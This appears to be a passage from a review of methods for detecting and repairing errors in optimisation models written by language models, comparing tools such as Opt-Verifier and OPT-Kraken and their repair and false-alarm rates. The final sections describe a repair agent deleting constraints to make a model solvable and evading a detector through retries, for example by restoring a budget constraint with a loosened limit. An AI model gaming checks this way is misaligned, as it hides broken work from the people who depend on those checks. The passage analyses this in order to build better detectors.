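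Li and Hai recommend acting on failed solver tests first and treating the language model's objections as advice. This works well for repair because someone can look up a questionable constraint before the agent restores or deletes anything.

### Acting on an alarm

False alarms do more damage when a program revises the model automatically. Zhang and colleagues ran Opt-Verifier's full process on 4,931 outputs that already had the right answer, and 511 ended up with a wrong one. The process still helped overall, because it corrected 2,139 outputs that had been wrong.

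OPT-Kraken tries to prevent such damage by limiting each repair. For a local error, it writes what *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* calls a contract, which specifies which parts of the model the repair may change, what the change should achieve and what must stay the same. In the paper's example, a model contains $5B \le 2A$ where the problem requires $5B \ge 2A$. The contract lets the repair reverse the inequality but not change its coefficients or the rest of the model.

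Larger errors can require a new model, which OPT-Kraken builds from the description. In every case, a separate check compares the result with the problem, and OPT-Kraken keeps the old version if the check fails. It can therefore remove an unsupported constraint without removing the constraints around it.

On the 801 DeepSeek models, OPT-Kraken corrected 36.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 0.6% of the right ones. Two elaborate sets of instructions without these limits corrected about 26% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% and 8.4% of the right ones. Removing only the contracts lowered the corrected share to 24.4% and raised the spoiled share to 1.1%. The difference in spoiled answers is about two models, so the better evidence for contracts is that OPT-Kraken corrected more errors with them.

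These scores depend on the final objective value or status, so they can miss a deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. Reviewers also read 330 selected models before and after repair, without knowing which version was which. The share that fully matched the problem rose from 2.7% to 51.8%, so nearly half of the repaired models still did not fully match.

### Mistakes in writing and deletions in repair

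None of these studies measures how often a detector catches a constraint that an agent deleted to make an infeasible model solvable. Opt-Verifier, ReLoop and SAC-Opt deal with mistakes that language models make when they first write a model, and the real outputs in OptArgus contain the same kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues study disagreements between mathematics and code. OPT-Kraken measures the share of answers that repairs spoil, but across repairs to generated models in general.

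Li and Hai's 846 deletions are the closest match to a repair agent's, since removing a constraint has the same effect whoever does it. But Li and Hai removed constraints from working models, while a repair agent removes one involved in a conflict, so its deletions may be easier or harder to detect.

A rule deleted during repair should be easier to find than one a language model omits when it first writes an optimisation model, because the omission leaves no earlier version containing the rule. A repair agent starts from a model that usually still contains the rule, so a program can list exactly what the agent removed. Deciding whether the removed rule belonged in the model is harder.

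Retries weaken a detector too. Suppose an agent responds to each alarm with another bad repair, and the detector catches 93.2% of them independently. The chance that at least one of five bad repairs gets through is

$$1 - 0.932^5 \approx 0.30.$$

The real chance could be higher if the agent can learn from the alarm what to avoid. An agent alerted to the missing budget constraint might put it back with a limit of \$6,000.
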